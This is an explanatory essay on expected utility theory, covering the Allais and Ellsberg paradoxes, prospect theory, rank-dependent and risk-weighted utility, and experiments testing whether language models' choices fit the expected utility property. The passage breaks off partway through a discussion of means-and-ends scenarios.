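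A common response is to keep expected utility as the standard for judging a decision but not as the procedure for making it. Thoma traces the distinction to Herbert Simon, who contrasted substantive with procedural rationality. If people are bad at working out expected utilities, they may get closer to the best action with a simple rule, such as taking an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 20%. We can compare such rules by how well they do on average and how much effort they take.

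Thinking also takes effort, which we can include in the calculation. In the example where the walker's umbrella could fail in a storm, checking the sky for dark clouds before deciding was worth 0.03. If the effort of going to the window lowers her utility by 0.05, she does better to take the umbrella without looking. But to find the 0.03, she had to work out what she would do after each observation, which may take more effort than going to the window. If she first calculates whether that calculation is worthwhile, the same problem arises again, so at some point she has to stop and rely on a habit or a guess. Thoma adds that it may be reasonable to solve a simplified problem even when the agent is fairly sure that the full problem has a different answer, as long as the simple answer is close enough.

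Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful machine may fall short of perfect coherence in ways people can't detect. It would then look to us like an expected utility maximiser. But we couldn't identify its utility function just from our failure to catch it in a mistake.

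## Human choices that break the property, and rival theories

In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices between lotteries. Many people, at first including Savage, answer them in a way that no utility function can explain.

### Allais's two choices

Imagine a draw from 100 tickets. The first choice is between lotteries A and B, and the second is between C and D. These are the payoffs given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

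| Lottery | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. A guarantees them a million, and they don't want to risk it for a chance of more. With either C or D they will probably win nothing anyway, so they accept a 10% chance instead of 11% for a much larger prize.

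To see that no utilities fit both preferences, write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three prizes. Then

U(A) − U(B) = u(1) − (0.89u(1) + 0.1u(5) + 0.01u(0)) = 0.11u(1) − 0.1u(5) − 0.01u(0)

U(C) − U(D) = (0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)) − (0.1u(5) + 0.9u(0)) = 0.11u(1) − 0.1u(5) − 0.01u(0)

The two differences are equal, so anyone with the expected utility property who prefers A to B also prefers C to D. This holds however much she dreads winning nothing and however little she cares about a second million. The common pattern violates independence because, within each pair, the 89 tickets give the same prize whichever lottery she picks.

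Allais meant this as an argument about how it is reasonable to choose. Mongin (2019) traces it to a 1952 conference on risk in Paris and reports that decision theorists began to treat it mainly as an empirical refutation of expected utility only in the late 1970s. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did much to bring about this change with *Prospect Theory* (1979), which reported how people chose between imaginary sums in Israeli pounds. In their version of Allais's problem, 82% of 72 people preferred a certain 2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

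Kahneman and Tversky also tested a second pattern that Allais had described, now known as the common-ratio effect. Of 95 people, 80% preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. With u(0) set at 0, the first preference requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8u(4,000), and the second requires it to be less.

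### Fragile patterns and noisy choices

Later experiments have not always reproduced the Allais pattern. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) examined data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. It is more likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see each lottery as a list of probabilities rather than as a series of stages. It tends to reverse when the risky lotteries divide their probability equally between the lowest and highest prizes. Kahneman and Tversky's version, with hypothetical prizes of 2,400 and 2,500, was close to the case most likely to produce the paradox.

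Noisy choices can produce the common-ratio effect even in someone who has the expected utility property. Suppose a person prefers the certain 3,000, but her choices are noisy, as in the Thurstonian model. Dividing the probabilities by four divides the utility gap between the options by four. If the gap in the first choice is one standard deviation of the noise, she takes the 3,000 84% of the time. In the second choice the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, so she takes the better chance of 3,000 60% of the time. If the noise in the two choices is independent, she shows the common-ratio pattern in 34% of pairs and the opposite pattern in 10%.

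To avoid this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked participants to state sums of money instead of choosing between lotteries. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, participants would state a sum m that is as good for certain as an 80% chance of 4,000, and a sum n such that a 25% chance of n is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility implies that u(m) and u(n) both equal 0.8u(4,000), so the two sums should match. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no systematic common-ratio preference.

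In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that noise can distort valuations too. Suppose a person's utility for x pounds is √x, and a gamble is worth 5 units to her, or £25. If noise adds or subtracts 1 unit with equal probability, her answers are £36 and £16, with an average of £26. When we divide all the probabilities by four, the same noise has four times the effect on the sum she names, so her answers are £81 and £1, with an average of £41. She appears to value the gamble more highly in the second task, although her utilities are the same.

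Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to count only reversals of the majority. If someone takes the safer option more than half the time in the first choice, she should also do so in the second, even with ordinary noise in her choices. In 143 experiments on the common-ratio effect, they found the effect in 41% and the opposite pattern in 7%. An earlier survey, which didn't require a reversed majority, found evidence consistent with the effect in 78%. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, each pattern appeared in 10% of cases. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think the difference arises partly because earlier researchers concentrated on prizes and probabilities that tend to produce the effect.

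The majority test is less reliable for groups whose members have different tastes. Suppose 60% of a group prefer the safer option by two standard deviations of noise, and 40% prefer the riskier one by eight. About 59% will choose the safer option in the first choice, but only 42% will in the second, where the gaps are a quarter as large, even though everyone's underlying preferences satisfy the axioms. Kahneman and Tversky's result is too large for this explanation. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large in both choices, any such group in which 80% take the certain 3,000 should have at least 55% taking the 3,000 in the second choice, but only 35% did.

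There is therefore good evidence that some people violate independence in some choices, but less agreement about where the violations occur. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan and colleagues mapped both of Allais's patterns over a wide range of lotteries. They found regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility can explain.

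### Prospect theory and rank-dependent utility

Prospect theory is the best known of these alternatives. Kahneman and Tversky offered it as a description of how people choose, not as a standard of rationality. It assumes that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of valuing their total wealth. Losses count for more than gains of the same size. People also replace each probability with a decision weight, which is higher than the probability when the probability is small and lower when it is large. Suppose the weights of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2 are 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26, and value is proportional to money. Then a certain 3,000 beats an 80% chance of 4,000, which is worth 0.61 × 4,000 = 2,440. But a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 1,040, which beats the 870 that a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth.

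Weighting each probability separately can make a lottery seem worth more than its largest prize. Suppose a 10% chance has a weight of 0.19. Ten slightly different prizes of just under $100, each with a 10% chance, then have a total weight of 1.9, so the lottery seems to be worth nearly $190. Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people would notice and reject options that are obviously worse. John Quiggin found a more systematic solution in 1982, which Tversky and Kahneman adopted in a later version of their theory.

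Quiggin's solution, rank-dependent utility, orders the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The value of the lottery is

V(L) = u(x₁) + w(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + w(Pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

where w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The agent is sure of at least the worst outcome, so that counts in full, and each improvement on it counts according to her chance of getting at least that much. If w(p) = p, the formula gives the expected utility.

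Suppose w(p) = p², which gives less weight to unlikely improvements, and that Allais's prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Lottery B offers a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.1 chance of $5 million, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

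The rank-dependent values fit the common pattern of preferring A to B and D to C. The ticket that pays nothing in B has a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, almost twice its probability, because it gives the worst result. Moving from C to D changes the same ticket's payoff from $1 million to nothing, but this lowers the chance of a prize only from 0.11 to 0.1, which reduces the weight of that chance by 0.0021.

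Psychologists disagree about whether people are attracted to certainty or repelled by the possibility of getting nothing. Both motives lead to the same choice between A and B. Stecher (2020) and his co-authors ran laboratory experiments that supported an aversion to receiving nothing and found little or no evidence of a special attraction to certainty. A low utility for $0 isn't enough to explain Allais's pattern, since the algebra holds for any value of u(0). The aversion would have to depend on whether getting nothing is possible at all, not just on how likely it is.

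### The same patterns without risk

People might also make these choices because lotteries are hard to evaluate. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes with $25 each and 10 with nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the boxes' average, here $22.50, for certain. Attitudes to risk can't affect the value of a mirror, so valuing this one at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

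The main experiment had 184 participants, who valued both versions. As prospect theory predicts, they valued lotteries with unlikely gains or likely losses at more than the expected payoff, and those with likely gains or unlikely losses at less. They made the same errors with the mirrors, on average about 97% as strongly. People with larger errors in one version also tended to have larger errors in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14% showed the pattern with the lotteries but not with the mirrors. Another sample of 113 students had more training and five times the usual incentives. Their errors were smaller in both versions, and about 82% as strong with the mirrors as with the lotteries.

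In a 2025 reply, *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argue that the experiment confused people. Three quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. In the remaining quarter, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale. This raises the average value of a 10% chance of $25, which should be $2.50, and lowers that of a 90% chance, which should be $22.50, so carelessness can look like uneven weighting of probabilities.

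Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were there to teach people the task, and that errors fell sharply as people got feedback. Even among those who made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors differed significantly from the correct one in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between the two versions remained. The critics' result depends on using the median, which in this group happens to fall where the errors disappear.

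Neither the mean nor the median settles the dispute. A minority of people answering at random can shift the mean without affecting the median, and 12.4% of the participants with no comprehension errors still gave incoherent answers. But the median can be zero even if a large minority make systematic errors. The experiment shows that some people make the classic errors even when no risk is involved, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour in earlier, simpler experiments has the same cause.

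If all violations of independence were errors of evaluation, we could learn little from them about what people want. But the errors are hard to identify. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, compared three methods: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and looking for the same behaviour in a related task where it is clearly a mistake, as Oprea did. The methods gave conflicting results about which choices people could improve and which attitudes to risk were genuine.

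Most of these experiments tell people the probability of each outcome. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), Hong, Fan and Wang asked 2,640 people which of two customers to target with a promotion. For example, one promotion might raise a customer's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, and the other might raise a different customer's from 5% to 10%. About half the participants also saw the resulting probabilities of zero, one or two sales. Seeing these probabilities changed their choices considerably but didn't raise their expected payoffs. Participants who didn't see them seemed to rely on simple features such as the size of each increase, so we may learn little from their choices about how they would value the lotteries themselves.

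### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which, unlike in Allais's lotteries, people don't know all the probabilities. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 or nothing. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each case, they prefer the bet with a known chance of winning.

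No probability function fits these choices. If an agent prefers $100 to nothing, the first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

and therefore P(black) > P(red). It makes no difference what the agent believes about yellow, because P(yellow) appears on both sides and cancels.

The Allais and Ellsberg patterns violate different parts of the expected utility equation. Allais's choosers know the probabilities, so the problem is how they combine those probabilities with utilities. Ellsberg's bets have only two prizes, so anyone with a single probability function can pick the bet more likely to win without averaging utilities. Rank-dependent utility therefore can't explain the Ellsberg pattern if it starts from one probability function.

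One response is to let the agent have a set Q of probability functions, one for each distribution she considers possible. Maxmin expected utility values an act f by its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in Q, of Σ P(s)u(f(s))

A related theory, Choquet expected utility, assigns a single number v to each event but doesn't require the numbers for separate events to sum to the number for their combination. It uses the rank-dependent formula but replaces w(Pᵢ) with v(E), where E is the event of getting outcome i or something better. In the table, winning $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. The Choquet column uses illustrative values of v: 1/9 for black, 1/9 for yellow, and 2/3 for the two together.

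| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Maxmin value | Choquet value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both theories fit the common pattern. Many find maxmin too pessimistic, since it treats the urn as if someone had filled it to make each bet as likely as possible to lose. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. If the weight on the highest is α, black is worth 2α/3 and "red or yellow" is worth (1 − α)/3 + α. The rule gives the Ellsberg pattern whenever α is less than ½.

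The case for using a set of probabilities rests on which bets seem reasonable as well as on which bets people make. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin imagined someone who can bet on two tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, but she knows nothing about the players in the second. She has no reason to favour either player in either match, so a single probability function assigns each player a ½ chance of winning. Yet it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first match. A set of functions can represent the difference in what she knows. A critic can reply that her ignorance about the second match gives her no practical reason to treat an even bet on it differently. Even those who accept sets may doubt maxmin, since other rules permit any act that is best according to at least one function in the set. These rules allow the Ellsberg choices but don't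 explain why most people make them.

### Whether the choices are mistakes

Savage at first chose as most people do when he considered Allais's problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he described rearranging the lotteries by ticket, as in the table of A, B, C and D. In each problem, 89 tickets give the same prize whichever option he takes, so he ignored them and asked what he wanted if one of the other 11 came up. Both problems then became a choice between a certain prize and a 10/11 chance of one five times as large. He preferred the certain prize, so he reversed his second choice and concluded that he had corrected an error.

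Savage's argument persuades only those who agree that the 89 tickets are irrelevant. If the single ticket comes up in B, the agent has lost a million she could have had for certain. In D she was likely to win nothing anyway. One defence of the common choices therefore includes regret in the outcome, so that B's worst result is "$0 and regret". This outcome can have a lower utility than a plain $0, which removes the contradiction.

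The regret may have to be severe, however. If the ordinary prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and "$0 and regret" has utility x, then A is better than B only if 0.89 + 0.2 + 0.01x is less than 1. So x must be below −9, which means the regret must lower utility by more than nine times the difference between winning $1 million and winning nothing. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, x just has to be below −1. Someone who defends her choices this way can therefore check whether the regret she expects is bad enough to justify them.

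This defence needs a limit, such as Gustafsson's or Pettit's rule for telling outcomes apart, because with unlimited redescription any preferences could be made to fit the theory. John Broome raised the further problem that the axioms require preferences between all lotteries over the listed outcomes, including impossible ones similar to Savage's nonsensical acts. One such lottery gives "$0 and regret at having passed up a certain million" to someone who never had the chance of a certain million.

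Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson developed a more systematic version of the defence within Jeffrey's theory. They let desirability apply to propositions about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. "I took the risk and got nothing, and would otherwise have had a guaranteed million" can then be less desirable than "I took the risk and got nothing, and would have had no guarantee otherwise". The agent still maximises expected desirability. But if she can care about any alternative she might have had, the theory excludes few choices unless we know in advance which alternatives matter to her.

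The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the averaging rule itself. She thinks a rational agent may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst possible result or the spread of its results. For example, someone who would enjoy a second cup of coffee as much as the first might still prefer one cup to an even chance of none or two, because she cares more about being sure of some coffee than about the chance of extra. As with Ben's dislike of uncertainty, expected utility theory can represent her caution only with a utility function that flattens, so that the second cup adds less utility than the first.

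In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, the agent has a utility function, a probability function and a risk function r. The formula is the rank-dependent one with r in place of w, but Buchak applies it to the agent's own beliefs and defends it as a standard of rational choice. Suppose the walker assigns utility 1 to staying dry without the umbrella, 0.8 to carrying it and 0 to getting wet, she gives rain a probability of 0.15, and r(p) = p². Leaving the umbrella is worth 0 + 0.85² × (1 − 0) = 0.7225, so she takes it, since carrying it is worth 0.8. Someone with the same utilities and probabilities who maximized expected utility would leave it, because leaving it has an expected utility of 0.85. If the agent's preferences satisfy suitable axioms, they determine her probabilities and risk function uniquely, and her utilities up to positive affine transformation, so we can tell from her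 choices whether her caution comes from her utilities or from her attitude to risk.

Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem supports treating attitudes to risk separately from the utility of money. Suppose a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor she is. If she maximises expected utility, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all, which is absurd. In Buchak's theory, someone with r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money refuses the first gamble, because it is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, but accepts the second if the prize is more than $3,000.

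Critics reply that independence is intuitively compelling, that breaking it leads to inconsistent plans, and that Buchak's agents will sometimes refuse free information. The last two problems arise in the Allais example, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The agent prefers A to B, by 1 to 0.9901. Suppose she could first learn whether the winning ticket is one of the 89. If it isn't, she must choose between a certain million, worth 1, and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so she would take the gamble. Looking first therefore gives her lottery B, which she now considers worse than A, so she would rather not know. An expected utility maximiser never has this reason to refuse free information, since she can always ignore it.

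Buchak's defenders can say that the agent should stick to her original plan, or that avoiding information is sometimes reasonable when it would lead her to take a risk she now rejects. The first reply requires her to act against her later preferences, and the second gives up a principle that many consider part of rationality. In 2017, Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a different problem. Even a guaranteed million leads to an uncertain future, so in Savage's grand world every prize is itself a gamble. They argue that when prizes are described this way, it is doubtful whether Buchak's theory still fits the Allais choices that motivated it.

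## Tests of the expected utility property in language models

Large language models are convenient for testing the expected utility property. A researcher can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Some experiments test whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, while others test whether it values a lottery at the average utility of the prizes, or whether it acts on its values. A model can rank outcomes consistently without valuing lotteries this way, and it can do both without acting on its values.

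### Ranking outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They tested 23 language models released in 2024 or earlier. Each question described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked the model which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with a single letter. The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order and fitted the Thurstonian model to the answers.

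They then used the fitted utilities to predict choices in pairs they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were correct 92.0% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for a simulated model that answers A or B at random. On average, 90.3% of GPT-4o's answers about a pair chose the same outcome. For the random model, this was 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 random answers usually don't split evenly between two outcomes. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Predictions were generally more accurate for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (correlation 0.756).

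The order of the options sometimes decided the answer. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. Mazeika and colleagues think that a constant A expresses indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as an even split, and for a wide range of models the utilities fitted this way predicted choices better. This is good evidence for their interpretation, but it also suggests that the gaps between utilities are hard to measure. If a model always picks the same outcome except when the two are close, and then always answers A, nearly all the averaged frequencies are 0%, 50% or 100%, which is enough to rank the outcomes but gives little information about the size of the gaps.

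The rankings were otherwise stable. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, they changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, renamed the options or put the questions after a long programming task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and kind of outcome, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

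Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of an outcome while the model processes its description. The probes did little better than chance for a model with one billion parameters, but were almost as accurate as the fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. The larger model's activity therefore contains information about how it ranks outcomes, although a probe can't show that the model uses this information when it chooses.

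### Gaps that depend on the question

Averaging utilities requires the gaps between them to be meaningful, as well as their order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give consistent gaps when they judge what someone else wants. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

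Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $400 for flight X and $500 for flight Y. If X costs $300 and Y costs $420, X leaves her $100 better off and Y $80, so Y would have to become $20 cheaper to match X. If the model answers that Y could cost $10 more and still match X, the two methods give different gaps and rank the flights differently.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers so that random variation would mostly cancel. They then looked for the utility function that came closest to reproducing all the averages. The only restriction was that the utility of an offer equals the value of the item, which could be anything, minus the price. The misfit columns below give the typical remaining error as a percentage of the average price. The last two columns are based on 48 comparisons between direct answers about two offers and answers about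 the separate items.

| Model | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels | Answers differ significantly | Preferred offer reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
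| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers divided the questions for each model into nine groups, one for each combination of a product and a description of a person. They could rule out a single utility function in all nine groups for five of the models, but in only four groups for Qwen, even though Qwen had the largest misfit for hotels. This is probably because Qwen's answers varied more, which makes a disagreement harder to establish, rather than because Qwen was more consistent.

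The preferred offer seldom changed, but the size of the gap often depended on the question. So a model can rank offers fairly consistently without having one set of utilities that we could average. However, the models were judging a described person's preferences, which may behave differently from the models' own choices between outcomes. Subtracting the price also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much she spends, which is more plausible for a flight than for rent. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay.

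### Lotteries with stated probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues tested the expected utility property by adding lotteries to the options. A standard lottery might offer a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They measured each model's error as the average distance between a lottery's fitted utility, U(L), and the probability-weighted mean utility of its prizes. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller errors; the correlation between score and error was −0.874.

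Although the error falls, even the best models still appear to have an average error of around 0.3, judging by the researchers' plot, whose axis runs from 0.3 to 1.0. That is 5% of the fitted utilities' range of about −3 to 3, but this comparison understates the error because few outcomes lie near the ends of the range.

We can get a better idea of its size by calculating the error for some simple ways of valuing lotteries. Suppose the utilities of outcomes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each lottery is an even chance of two unrelated outcomes.

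| How the model values a lottery | Average error |
|---|---|
| At the average utility of the prizes | 0 |
| At 0, whatever the prizes are | 0.56 |
| At a random point on the scale for outcomes | 0.98 |

By this standard, the weakest models value lotteries almost at random, and the best have about half the error of a model that ignores the prizes. The best models clearly respond to what is in a lottery, but an error of 0.3 is too large to treat the equation as exact. The benchmarks would differ for other sets of lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues report results for a random model only in their tests of the ranking.

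Part of the trend may come from noise. Suppose a model has the property exactly, but each fitted utility has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. For an even chance of two outcomes, the error in U(L) has a standard deviation of s, and the error in the average of the two outcomes' utilities has one of s/√2. The difference between these errors has a standard deviation of √1.5 × s, or about 1.22s, and an average size of about 0.98s. If s falls from 1 to 0.3, the measured error falls from 0.98 to 0.29. That drop covers nearly the whole range on the plot, even though the model's adherence to the property hasn't changed.

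Less capable models give less consistent answers, so noise probably accounts for some of the improvement, but it is a less convincing explanation of the error that remains in the best models. When the researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, GPT-4o's fitted utilities correlated with the original ones at more than 0.99. That corresponds to an s of at most about 0.1, which would produce an average error of 0.1. If GPT-4o's error is close to 0.3, most of it must have another source. The model may not be averaging, or the Thurstonian assumption of normal noise may have led to the wrong spacing between the outcomes' utilities.

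The sign of the errors would help to distinguish noise from a real departure from the property. Random errors push U(L) above the average about as often as below it. If a model is risk-averse in utility, U(L) would fall below the average for most lotteries. The mean absolute error doesn't show this difference, because it counts −0.3 and 0.3 the same.

A more demanding test could use the curves the researchers fitted to models' utilities for different quantities of the same good, such as the number of lives saved in a country. A logarithmic curve, U(N) = a × ln N + b, often fitted very well. A model with such a curve and the expected utility property should be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving one or a hundred, since ln 10 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 100, even though the gamble saves 50.5 people on average. If the model prefers the gamble, either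 the logarithmic curve misdescribes its utilities or it doesn't value a lottery at the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### The axioms and gambles for money

We can also test the axioms without fitting utilities first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models choices designed to check completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored each model by the proportion of its decisions that satisfied these axioms. Across model families and sizes, models scored consistently higher when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without this step often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that it makes little sense to estimate utilities for them. Mazeika and colleagues required an immediate one-letter answer, so their results may understate how well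 the same models could do if they reasoned first.

For a closer look at risk, Tak and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They offered it a choice between a sure sum S and a gamble that pays G with probability p and otherwise nothing. The model switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at the point where the expected payoff, pG, exceeded S. The researchers also estimated how it weights probabilities, using the formula

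w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

If α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p. With α = 0.65 and β = 1, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.18 and a 90% chance gets 0.79, the kind of distortion prospect theory attributes to people. Qwen3-4B's curve was close to w(p) = p, and its utility for money was nearly linear. The model also showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

An agent that maximises expected money has the expected utility property, with utility proportional to money. But these results don't show that Qwen3-4B averages utilities in general. A model that can reason in writing can multiply $100 by 10%, compare the result with $5 and choose the larger number. This is a standard textbook exercise, which a model could have learned without having any utility for money. The model can't do the same calculation for a lottery between a kayak and a fall in global poverty unless it first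 puts numbers on the prizes.

Gambles with a single prize are also a weak test of independence. Suppose an agent's utility for x dollars is √x and it gives a probability p the weight √p. Its utility for a gamble that pays $G with probability p is then √p × √G, which equals its utility for a sure $S exactly when S = pG. This agent names the same sure sums as one that maximises expected money, although it breaks the independence axiom. The two agents differ on a gamble with two prizes, such as an even chance of $36 or $100. This gamble is worth $68 to the agent that maximises expected money. For the other agent, the rank-dependent formula gives 6 + √0.5 × (10 − 6) = 8.83, the utility of about $78.

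Qwen3-4B did depart from expected payoffs when the odds were unknown. It strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. This resembles the Ellsberg pattern, but by itself it is consistent with expected utility, because the model may assign the winning colour in the unknown mixture a probability below 50%. To rule that out, we would have to swap the winning and losing colours. If the model still preferred the known chance, its two choices would imply that each colour was less than 50% likely, which no single probability function allows when there are only two colours.

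Tak and colleagues also tried to change the model's emotional state. When the prompt told it to act as if afraid, it never gambled, however good the odds. A subtler method, adding a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activity, reduced gambling but left the model sensitive to the expected payoff. Both methods lowered the axiom scores slightly. Because the questions stated the probabilities, fear could not have acted by changing how the model interpreted evidence about the odds. In the fitted curves, the change comes partly from a flatter utility function and partly from lower weights on probabilities, but single-prize gambles can't fully separate the two, as the example with square roots shows.

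### Events whose probabilities the model must supply

A model doesn't need its own world model to evaluate a lottery when the question states the probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also tested implicit lotteries, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. They compared the model's utility for this event with the average of its utilities for victories by individual candidates. The difference between the two was again smaller in more capable models, though the correlation was weaker (−0.676). The researchers concluded that models do more than put stated probabilities into a formula and seem to take the underlying events into account.

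Calculating the average requires a probability for each candidate, and Mazeika and colleagues don't explain how they chose theirs. According to Jeffrey's averaging rule, the weights should be the model's own probabilities for the candidates, given that a Democrat wins. In the earlier example with three candidates, those weights gave an average of 56, but equal weights would have given 60. If a researcher used equal weights, an agent that follows the rule perfectly would appear to have an error of 4, and one that ignores the candidates' chances might appear to have no error.

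The test is also easy to pass when the possible results have similar utilities. Suppose a model assigns utilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to victories by three Democratic candidates. Their weighted average is between 0.4 and 0.6 whatever the probabilities, so if the model assigns 0.5 to a Democratic victory, its error is at most 0.1, even if it has no opinion about who is likely to win. It may just give similar values to similar sentences. A better test would use results whose utilities are far apart. If one candidate's victory has a utility of 0, the other's has a utility of 1, and the model thinks the first is nine times as likely, then the party's victory should have a utility of 0.1.

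The most direct way to test whether a model merges its beliefs and values is to measure them separately. We could ask the model in one set of conversations how likely each candidate is to win, and in another set which victories it prefers. Together, the answers predict how it should value a victory by the party. We could then tell it that the favourite has withdrawn, as candidate A did in the earlier example. Its utilities for victories by the other candidates should stay the same, but its utility for a victory by the party should change by an amount we can calculate in advance. A failure would still be hard to interpret, because models, like people, may state probabilities that differ from the ones that influence their choices.

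Mazeika and colleagues came closer to such a test in an experiment on means and ends. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and he ends up either promoted or burnt out. The chance of promotion is 70% if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't. If the model values the starting states only for what they lead to, then

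U(works hard) = 0.7 × U(promoted) + 0.3 × U(burnt out)

U(doesn't) = 0.2 × U(promoted) + 0.8 × U(burnt out)

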